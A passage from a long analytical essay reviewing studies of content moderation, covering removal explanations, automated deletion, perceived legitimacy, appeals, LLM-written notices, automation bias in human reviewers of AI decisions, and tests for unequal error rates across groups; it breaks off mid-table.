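Suppose the resident whose post about the oaks disappeared receives a full explanation. The resident might then feel fairly treated, avoid violent figures of speech in future, or get the post back. These outcomes don't always occur together, though people who argue about moderation often treat them as one. For example, the resident might find the notice reasonable and never write "kill" again, even though the original post broke no rule and is still down.

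Researchers know most about what users post after a removal, which they track in field studies, and how fair or trustworthy people find a decision, which they ask about in experiments. Neither method usually establishes whether the decision was right.

### What users post after a removal on Reddit

Much of the field evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. Volunteers run these communities, often with the help of bots, and frequently explain removals in public comments. Researchers can therefore see who received an explanation and what that person posted next.

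Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used regression models to link explanations to later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that a platform doesn't need a person to write each notice if its only aim is to prevent repeat violations.

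However, moderators choose which users receive explanations. They may explain removals more often to newcomers who seem well-meaning, and communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. In either case, users who received explanations would behave better afterwards even if the explanations had no effect. A regression can adjust only for differences recorded in the data, and Reddit's public data don't show who read the explanations.

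*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a post was removed, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when moderators gave an explanation or guidelines.

Public explanations may also affect people who merely see them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, with 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months. They matched users who had commented in a thread with a removal explanation to similar users who had not. The bystanders posted and interacted significantly more over the next six months, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. The researchers had no record of what people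 viewed, so they treated commenting in a thread as a sign of having seen the explanation. People who join such threads may also differ from the others in ways that the matching did not account for.

### Bots, people and the wording of notices

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit removal explanations sent to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. The study compared different senders and wordings, but did not include users who received no explanation. The senders were bots, individual moderators, and shared "modteam" accounts that don't reveal which moderator is writing.

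The researchers gave each user a score between 0 and 1 for self-censorship, meaning an unusually steep drop in posting, and another for resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. They then calculated compliance as

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance).

A compliant user keeps posting and rarely gets into trouble again. Average compliance was 0.045 higher after a bot's message than after an individual moderator's, and 0.078 higher than after a modteam's. Self-censorship was lower by 0.072 and 0.085 respectively. Zhou and colleagues did not measure what users thought, but their guess is that people take a bot's message less personally, and that a modteam account makes an appeal feel impossible because it is neither clearly a person nor clearly a machine.

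At least part of the difference may come from the kinds of violation involved. More than half of the bots' messages, 5.6 million out of 10.2 million, concerned "account issues", such as an account that was too new or had too little karma (the points users earn when others like their posts), compared with about 15 percent of individual moderators' messages. A newcomer can solve an account issue by waiting, without learning anything about what to post. This can't account for the whole difference, because bots had an advantage in every category of violation, and it was largest for harmful or illegal content. But subreddits that let a bot handle threats may differ in many ways from those that don't.

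Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance from users, and the association was much stronger for harmful content than for account issues. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance. Moderators may write their longest messages to the users who have already caused the most trouble, which would explain the first association even if longer messages don't provoke resistance. Resistance was close to zero for most users, so these results depend on a small minority.

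### Automated deletion on Facebook

Facebook's classifiers allow a stronger research design. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments that adult US users posted in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The study looked at a classifier for violence and incitement with two cut-offs. Software hid comments that scored between the two, so that readers saw them only after changing a setting. It deleted comments that scored above the higher cut-off and sent the users who posted them a warning.

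A comment just above the deletion cut-off is almost the same as one just below it, so a sudden difference in what happens next probably comes from the deletion. The cut-off wasn't absolute, because users' reports could lead to the deletion of a lower-scoring comment and other systems could spare a higher-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which divides one jump by another:

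effect of deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the chance of deletion.

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer later violations per user.

The actual estimates were large compared with what normally happened just below the cut-off:

| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of deletion |
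|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: later comments hidden or deleted, 7 days | 0.23 | 0.12 fewer |
| First-time offenders: comments and posts, 7 days | 13 | 4.6 fewer |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | 0.95 fewer |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: all later comments | 27.7 | 13.2 fewer |

After 28 days, first-time offenders were posting at close to their old rate, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. In short threads, other participants also broke fewer rules after Facebook deleted a comment. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect in any of these cases.

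This is good evidence that deletion changes behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that removals by volunteer moderators on the subreddit ChangeMyView reduced later rule-breaking. But the Facebook study can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning, and it didn't compare different explanations. Its findings also apply only to comments that scored near the cut-offs, and someone who posts a threat that scores far above them may react quite differently.

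The study also doesn't show that Facebook deleted the right comments. The researchers measured later violations by counting what Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who learned to write threats that the software missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. Someone whose harmless joke was deleted might make fewer jokes, which would also count as success. Facebook acknowledges in its policy on violence that people often make threats they don't mean, so some of the borderline comments were presumably not serious threats.

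### Explanations and the feeling of fairness

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not understand why their post was removed. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. But users chose whether to read the guidelines, and those who did may already have been more willing to accept the rules.

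Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant sees. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a removal of either hate speech or profanity. They varied whether the moderator was a person or an algorithm, and whether the notice gave no reason, a link to the community guidelines or a specific reason. The link made people rate the outcome as less fair and trust the moderator less. Participants also considered the algorithm more transparent than the human moderator, especially when neither gave a reason, which the researchers had not expected.

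The result about links suggests that notices like the inadequate one for the oaks post, which named "safety" and pointed to a help centre, may leave people less satisfied than no notice at all, though they take the platform almost no effort to send. However, the participants were judging the removal of somebody else's post, and a person who has just lost their own might be glad of even a link.

### Who decides

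In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) tested whether people trust moderation more when a human takes part. They randomly assigned 676 people to 18 conditions that varied the moderator (AI, a human or both), how open the system was, and whether it had flagged the post, which concerned hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On the whole, people trusted AI as much as humans. Their trust depended on which mental shortcut the word "AI" triggered, such as the idea that machines are objective or that they can't grasp nuance. Letting people give the algorithm feedback raised trust because it gave them a sense of agency. The experiment did not test whether the feedback improved the system's decisions. In Penn State's account of the study, Molina said future work could help people understand AI as well as trust it.

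*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of decision-maker: paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. Each of 93 US Facebook users saw four decisions about real posts that divided opinion. They rated each decision-maker on five statements about satisfaction, trust, fairness and authority, which together gave a score from 5 to 25.

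Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences were not statistically significant, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest one. When participants compared the four directly, 51 percent called the algorithm the most impartial and 41 percent called the experts the most trustworthy.

Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each point on the agreement scale raised the score by about 1.9, so a two-point difference in agreement outweighed any difference between decision-makers. This makes it hard for a platform to win people over by changing only its procedure, at least on posts that people disagree about.

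The researchers had chosen every outcome at random, so the "experts" were no more accurate than the "algorithm". Participants still considered the experts more legitimate. The label alone raised perceived legitimacy by nearly two points, so a platform could gain legitimacy by advertising an expert panel whose rulings were no more accurate than before.

A later experiment with TikTok users in Indonesia (304 people) and Pakistan (303) produced a similar result. According to *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect in both countries. The type of moderator and the chance to contest the decision made little difference on their own.

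### Appeals

In the same experiment, a right to contest an algorithm's decision increased perceived legitimacy only when people already liked the outcome. When they disliked it, the right significantly reduced perceived legitimacy. The finding doesn't establish why, but a right of appeal may raise hopes that the unwelcome decision then disappoints.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested appeals in an online experiment. People faced an unfavourable automated decision and received either one of several forms of appeal or none. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. The appeals people wrote suggest a reason. Many contested the particular decision, but others objected to automation itself, inconsistent enforcement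 or moderation in general, which someone reviewing a single post cannot resolve.

This result is some evidence against the argument from dignity, which holds that being heard has value whatever the outcome. It doesn't refute that argument, because nobody in the experiment lost an account that provided their income. The experiment also tested the offer of an appeal more than the experience of a good one, and users who appeal may hardly be heard at all. One participant in the interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described appealing on TikTok as clicking a button and never learning what happens next.

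A clearer notice or a politer process does not meet some users' needs. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a "real name" policy. Brown Eyes already had a good idea of what had gone wrong. An explanation would have added little because he needed someone to accept that his name was real.

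Feeling fairly treated may make users more willing to report posts. In a 2025 study by Katsaros and colleagues, summarised in the lecture slides *Psychology of Content Moderation*, users of a social network for neighbours who thought moderation was fairer later reported more posts. Of the users who had lost a post, 64 percent had also reported someone else's. A platform that treats people badly when it removes their posts may therefore lose some of the reports it needs to find violations it missed. But the users who reported more may already have been more cooperative.

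### Notices written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different notice for every user, and research from 2025 and 2026 has begun to examine tailored messages. Little of this research involves people whose posts have been removed.

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) used language models to simulate the users as well. Each simulated user had a set of personality traits, and the researchers ran the same conversations with different kinds of moderation. Personalised messages reduced toxicity most, mainly among the most toxic simulated users. Simulation lets researchers compare the same conversation with and without a message, which is impossible with a real person. But a language model trained on many descriptions of how people respond to polite correction may just reproduce the expected response. Real users can also be bored,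 angry or determined to get round the rules.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) studies replies that argue with a toxic post, as an alternative to removing it. It compares generic replies with ones that language models tailored to the user's profile, the conversation or the community's norms. The tailored replies could be more persuasive. A removal notice, however, has to tell the user what the platform decided and why, and it may do so less honestly if it draws on the user's profile to persuade them.

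Tailoring can also produce unequal notices. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five ways a model's justifications can differ between demographic groups: length, emotional tone, certainty, faithfulness to the decision, and register (how formal or difficult the language is). A platform could remove posts in two dialects at the same rate but send patient explanations to speakers of one and curt explanations to speakers of the other, a difference that comparing error rates would not detect.

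Models can also take part in appeals. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that summarise evidence for reviewers and write justifications based on the platform's rules. It also cites research in which one model writes the case against a post, another writes the case for it and a third decides, which improved decisions on ambiguous content. This could give the user's side more attention than a hurried moderator would. But none of the user studies described above randomly assigned real appeals to a person or a language model, so neither Meta nor its critics can learn from them how people would react to the change.

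### When a good explanation defends a bad decision

A persuasive explanation can make people accept a wrongful removal. Most users can't see the evidence behind a decision, so they have to judge it by how reasonable the notice sounds. A language model's rationale can sound reasonable even when the decision is wrong.

Suppose a platform tries three kinds of notice, and 10 percent of its removals are wrong. The figures are invented:

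| Notice | Users who accept a correct removal | Users who accept a wrongful removal | Acceptance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Persuasive | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| Specific | 70% | 20% | 65% |

The persuasive notice has the higher overall acceptance rate, so a platform that surveyed its users about fairness would choose it. But it makes people more likely to accept any decision, right or wrong. The specific notice quotes the words at issue and states how the platform interpreted them, so people whose posts broke the rule mostly accept the decision, while those whose posts the software misread can see the mistake. In this example, 80 percent of wrongly treated users reject the decision under the specific notice, compared with 35 percent under the persuasive one. If only people who reject a decision appeal, and they do so at the same rate under both notices, the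 specific notice leads to more than twice as many appeals against wrongful removals.

The most common measures would wrongly favour the persuasive notice. It produces higher fairness ratings, fewer complaints and perhaps more cautious posting, but more harmless posts stay down. An explanation that helps users should widen the gap between the second and third columns, and researchers can measure that gap only if they know which removals were wrong.

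A platform could run such a test without leaving any threats online, because it would remove the same posts either way and vary only the notice. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that experiments on moderation are ethically difficult when some harmful posts have to stay up, and this design avoids that problem. In the EU, the platform couldn't withhold the statement of reasons, but it could randomly vary the wording above the legal minimum. It would compare everyone who was sent each version, since counting only people who opened the notice could distort the result. Experts who hadn't seen the notices would then judge which posts in a sample had been wrongly removed, and the platform would count how many of those had been restored under each version.

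## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Human review reverses a wrongful removal only if the reviewer notices that the AI was wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers must compare people who see the AI's verdict with people who don't, using cases with known right answers. Few such experiments involve moderation, and even fewer involve working moderators. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, lending, fact-checking and parole, where the reviewer's job is similar but the stakes, pace and information differ.

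### Experiments in moderation

People can check a classifier before it acts, instead of checking its decisions one by one. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 US crowdworkers tried this with a model that detects toxic comments. Most of them searched a collection of comments, saw how the model rated each one, and picked at least ten keywords for which they trusted its ratings. The model could then report only comments that it rated toxic and that contained one of those keywords. A comparison group never saw the model and wrote rules that report every comment containing a listed keyword, like those Reddit's volunteer moderators use.

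Combining keywords with the model gave higher precision than the model alone, both on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and on Reddit comments, which didn't. The combination was more precise than the plain keyword rules only on Wikipedia. On Reddit the model was so weak that even with a very strict cut-off, only 58 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic, and listing slurs worked about as well. Some participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. They wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their rules taken together were less precise than the plain ones, possibly because the list included swear words that Reddit users also use in friendly comments.

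This method suits moderation because a few people can set limits on a system that makes millions of decisions. A platform could let its nudity classifier remove most images by itself but send any image containing medical words to a person, which might have saved the breast cancer post. However, Lai and colleagues didn't count toxic comments that didn't match the chosen keywords as mistakes, so a set of rules could score well while leaving many violations up.

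*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations affected the speed of working moderators. Structured explanations of why a post might be hateful cut decision time by 7.4 percent, or about a second and a half on a 20-second decision. Generic explanations did not change their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Faster decisions aren't necessarily better, since a moderator can also save time by trusting a wrong explanation.

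Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Those who worked unaided showed five biases towards the more powerful party. Others saw suggestions that they were told came from an AI, though the researchers had prepared them from real moderators' judgments. The suggestions eased four biases and eliminated one, but they also strengthened one and introduced another. The experiment tested how people respond to good advice labelled as AI, so it doesn't show how they handle a language model's mistakes.

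An AI could also help reviewers by pointing out what an existing recommendation has missed, instead of defending it. For the post about the oaks, it might mention the peaceful meeting and the banners rather than repeat the words "kill somebody". Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to supply such hints and reported that the hints improved people's decisions in a moderation task. Meta and its critics most need to know how many of a language model's mistakes a working moderator would catch, but none of these studies shows this.

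### Automation bias

Summarizing earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a moderator confirms a wrongful removal. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when a moderator overlooks a threat because the software rated the post harmless.

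The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Content reviewers would probably also correct fewer errors if their moderation tool let them confirm a decision with one click but made them write a justification for overruling it.

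For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer. Without help, people were right 62.5 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 percent, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

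AI help took away much of this advantage:

| | People unaided | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy where Google's Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on all items, with help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy on all items, with help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People who had help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes but did better where the model was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform that looked only at its reviewers' overall accuracy would not notice that they were correcting fewer mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the help caused the differences.

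Explanations don't necessarily stop people from relying too much on AI. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the AI's judgment along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the items the AI got wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A moderator can easily check a quotation from a post, but not a claim that a phrase is an insult in a dialect they don't speak.

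Crowdworkers may also defer to AI more than professionals would. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker bias. Experienced moderators may therefore check AI decisions better than the people in most experiments. But moderators with demanding quotas have the same incentive as crowdworkers to finish quickly.

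Whether a human checker helps also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others, which covered 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although this difference disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. If Meta is right that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, having those reviewers confirm every verdict could make decisions worse, unless they have information the models lack.

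### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer may let a mistake pass because they can't recognise it, or because they suspect it but don't feel sure enough to object. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their readiness to object.

Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. Two reviewers are equally able to tell the difference, but one needs less evidence before objecting:

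| | Readier to object | Slower to object |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals reversed, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct removals reversed, out of 900 | 90 | 15 |
| Mistakes after review | 110 | 65 |

If *H* is the share of wrongful removals that a reviewer objects to and *F* the share of correct ones, then

ability: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Both reviewers have an ability of about 2.1, but their thresholds are 0.2 and 1.1. The slower reviewer makes fewer mistakes in total, yet leaves 50 harmless posts down, compared with 20 for the other. The readier reviewer even adds to the 100 mistakes that the software made alone.

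Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method to study how AI recommendations affect people's judgment. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than that of unaided people, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no AI.

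Participants who knew more about such puzzles had greater ability, but their knowledge didn't affect their thresholds. This suggests that expertise may not protect people from the shift, though the study didn't include professionals.

The threshold here is for saying "yes, the theme is present", which in moderation would correspond to "yes, this post breaks the rule". If recommendations affect moderators in the same way, moderators will confirm violations on weaker evidence. They will wrongly remove more posts and miss fewer violations, possibly with no change in overall accuracy. Mistakes in a word puzzle harm no one, so the size of the shift may be quite different when a moderator is looking at a possible death threat.

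### Whether a checker prevents discrimination

The largest experiment on this question comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI left both out, which lowered accuracy from about 92 percent to 85 percent.

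Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI didn't eliminate bias by nationality, partly because the professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

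Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as reluctance to follow algorithms, not automation bias. The professionals often overruled the AI, but not in the cases where it discriminated. A platform that reports how often its moderators overrule the software may therefore give a false impression of how well they protect users from the software's biases.

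The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. EU law relies partly on warnings of the kind the professionals received. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this requirement neglects other causes of the bias, including the system's design and the organisation in which people use it. Most moderation falls outside the Act, but a platform that relied on a training video about bias would be open to the same criticism.

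In a US hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people picked three of five candidates to interview, using simulated AI advice with different degrees of racial bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices followed the advice. In both hiring experiments, participants could see or infer each candidate's group and compare candidates side by side. A moderator usually sees one post at a time and may not recognise its dialect, so there is little reason to expect moderators to notice such biases more easily.

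Telling people about an AI's bias while they were deciding seemed to work better in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 48 people in the United States decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were adapted from real court data. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when they decided alone to 17 with an AI recommendation, and to 11 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

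However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so random mistakes also counted as bias, and random gaps shrink as people make more decisions. Someone who judged every candidate with 60 percent accuracy, whatever their race, would still show a gap by chance:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected by chance |
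|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

The number of decisions could therefore account for the entire fall. Daish and colleagues' simulation beforehand had led them to judge that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but the fall is too close to what chance would produce to ignore. The setup was also artificial, since the AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time and the researchers generated the bias charts at random. Participants agreed with the AI 59 percent of the time without the chart and 57 percent with it, which isn't a significant difference. The idea still deserves a test in content moderation, with the same number of posts in each condition.

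### What Green's review asks of lawmakers

Before most of these experiments, Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular decision, not supervision of a whole system. He found that the policies assume people can do this, while most of the research suggests they can't do it reliably. He also argues that the policies give governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

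Green proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm and give evidence that any human checking works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

The later evidence supports him on discrimination, but "can't" is too strong a claim about accuracy. Unaided people in the study by Shi and colleagues corrected more than a third of the models' mistakes, and experts on familiar tasks seem to defer less. His remedy also fits some government decisions better than moderation, because a platform with a billion posts a day can't go back to deciding cases by hand as a welfare agency can. The burden of proof does carry over. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but it doesn't require platforms to show that those staff catch mistakes.

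### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to judge a post before they see the software's verdict has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance, and it fits the finding that people corrected more of a model's errors when they worked unaided. In moderation, hiding the verdict isn't quite enough, because a post's presence in the queue already suggests something is wrong with it. A platform could mix in ordinary posts that nobody had flagged, so that reviewers couldn't assume a violation.

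Another approach is to show reviewers the arguments for each answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. Reading the arguments made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The approach might therefore be more useful for appeals than for routine review, since wrongful removals are probably more common among appealed posts.

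Evidence for adding a second reviewer is indirect but encouraging. Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of a person and a model overlapped less (a correlation of 0.41) than those of two models (0.60). A platform would thus gain more from adding an independent person than from adding a second language model. But it is hard to decide whom to believe when the person and the model disagree. The researchers tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer. On average, even the best rule for each set-up did 0.3 points worse than the better source alone, so disagreements probably need another careful human review.

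Giving people more time per case may not be enough to improve their decisions. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who received one took 28.9 seconds. The slower group kept a steadier threshold but wasn't significantly more accurate overall. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

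The case against extreme time pressure is stronger. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. They also cite field studies in which moderators who were under pressure or had vague rules were stricter with people who wrote bluntly or in everyday language. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that mental load worsens automation bias. These findings link working conditions to accuracy and unequal treatment, but none comes from an experiment that gave moderators different quotas and counted their mistakes.

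The evidence on authority to overrule the AI comes mainly from interviews. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge their employer's guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Formal permission to overrule would do little to help a moderator whose manager treats every disagreement with the software as an error.

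Reviewers should make better decisions in languages they know well, because they have to understand a joke to recognise that it is harmless. None of the experiments compared fluent and less fluent moderators, however, and the closest evidence is about staff numbers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI ranks posts and people review the likeliest violations. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce people's exposure to hate speech in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, because the volume of posts and how well the software detected hate speech differed between the two languages. A platform that divided its reviewers equally between languages would leave Arabic speakers much less protected.

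None of the experiments here tested planted cases, but these would show whether the other remedies work. If a platform secretly gave a reviewer 100 posts that the software had wrongly flagged and 100 that it had correctly flagged, it could calculate the reviewer's ability and threshold. A reviewer who caught 80 of the wrong flags would have a true catch rate of roughly 72 to 88 percent. The correct flags are necessary because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The results would also give reviewers the feedback that the professionals said they lacked.

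### Human inconsistency

Supporters of automation argue that human reviewers are too inconsistent to be a reliable standard. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI advice to judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes a trade-off between consistency and information. An algorithm uses only recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and previous offences, and generally applies them consistently. A judge can also consider things the records omit, such as remorse, but may be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's manner. Replacing the judge with an algorithm removes both the random variation and the extra information.

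Their review doesn't settle which loss matters more. Comparisons between algorithms and people have given mixed results. Judges often overrule the algorithms, and there is little evidence about when this improves their decisions. The balance may favour software more in moderation than in court, because a hurried moderator may have little information that the software lacks.

Consistency helps only when the software is right. Suppose 10,000 harmless posts contain a slang term that sounds like a threat. If the software classifies the term as a threat, it removes all 10,000. If individual reviewers misread the term 30 percent of the time, they remove 3,000, and the platform learns from their disagreements that there is a problem. If the software classifies the term correctly, it removes none, and avoiding the reviewers' 3,000 mistakes is a good argument for automation.

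To find out which situation it is in, a platform has to give the same posts to the software and to several reviewers, without showing either side the other's verdicts. People who understand the slang then have to decide the correct verdict for each post. Reviewers who have spent months confirming the software's verdicts would be a poor choice for that job, because they may have learned to classify the term as the software does.

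## Tests of moderation systems for unequal error rates

When software misreads a slang term, it removes posts by the people who use that term, who often belong to the same community. A discrimination test measures whether a system makes more mistakes with one group than with another. Outside researchers can test only systems they can query or download, so most results concern models that platforms buy or adapt. Researchers can use these results to decide which mistakes to look for in the private systems of Meta or YouTube, but not to estimate how often those systems make them.

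### How to measure a gap

A tester first decides whether to compare groups of people who write posts, such as speakers of two dialects, or groups of people whom posts are about. Wrongful removals mainly hurt writers, while missed violations mainly hurt the people a post attacks.

The tester then needs comparable posts. The tester can write matched posts that differ in only one respect, such as "My Muslim neighbours are having a party" and "My Christian neighbours are having a party". Any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the changed word. The tester can also take a random sample of real posts, which shows how many posts each group loses. But groups write about different subjects. If speakers of one language post more about a war, software that misclassifies war reporting as threats will remove more of their harmless posts, even if it handles the language itself well. Those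 speakers are still harmed, but the platform has to fix how the software classifies war reporting rather than how it handles their language.

Next, people who know the language or dialect well label every post without seeing the software's decisions. If they misread posts in the same way the software misclassifies them, the test will count the software's mistakes as correct and find no gap in error rates.

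Finally, the tester divides each group's wrongful removals by all of its harmless posts, including those the software left up. Dividing by the group's total removals would instead give the share of removals that were wrong. EFF's wording does not make clear which of these Meta measured to get the leaked 77 percent figure for Arabic posts.

Small samples can't reveal small gaps. If the true rates of wrongful removal are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of harmless posts needed from each group is about

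*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A test needs about 2,300 posts per group to detect a gap between error rates of 1 and 2 percent. This sample size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0295 / 0.0001, where 0.0295 is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two rates and 0.0001 is the square of the gap between them. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

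| True rates of wrongful removal | Harmless posts needed per group |
|---|---|
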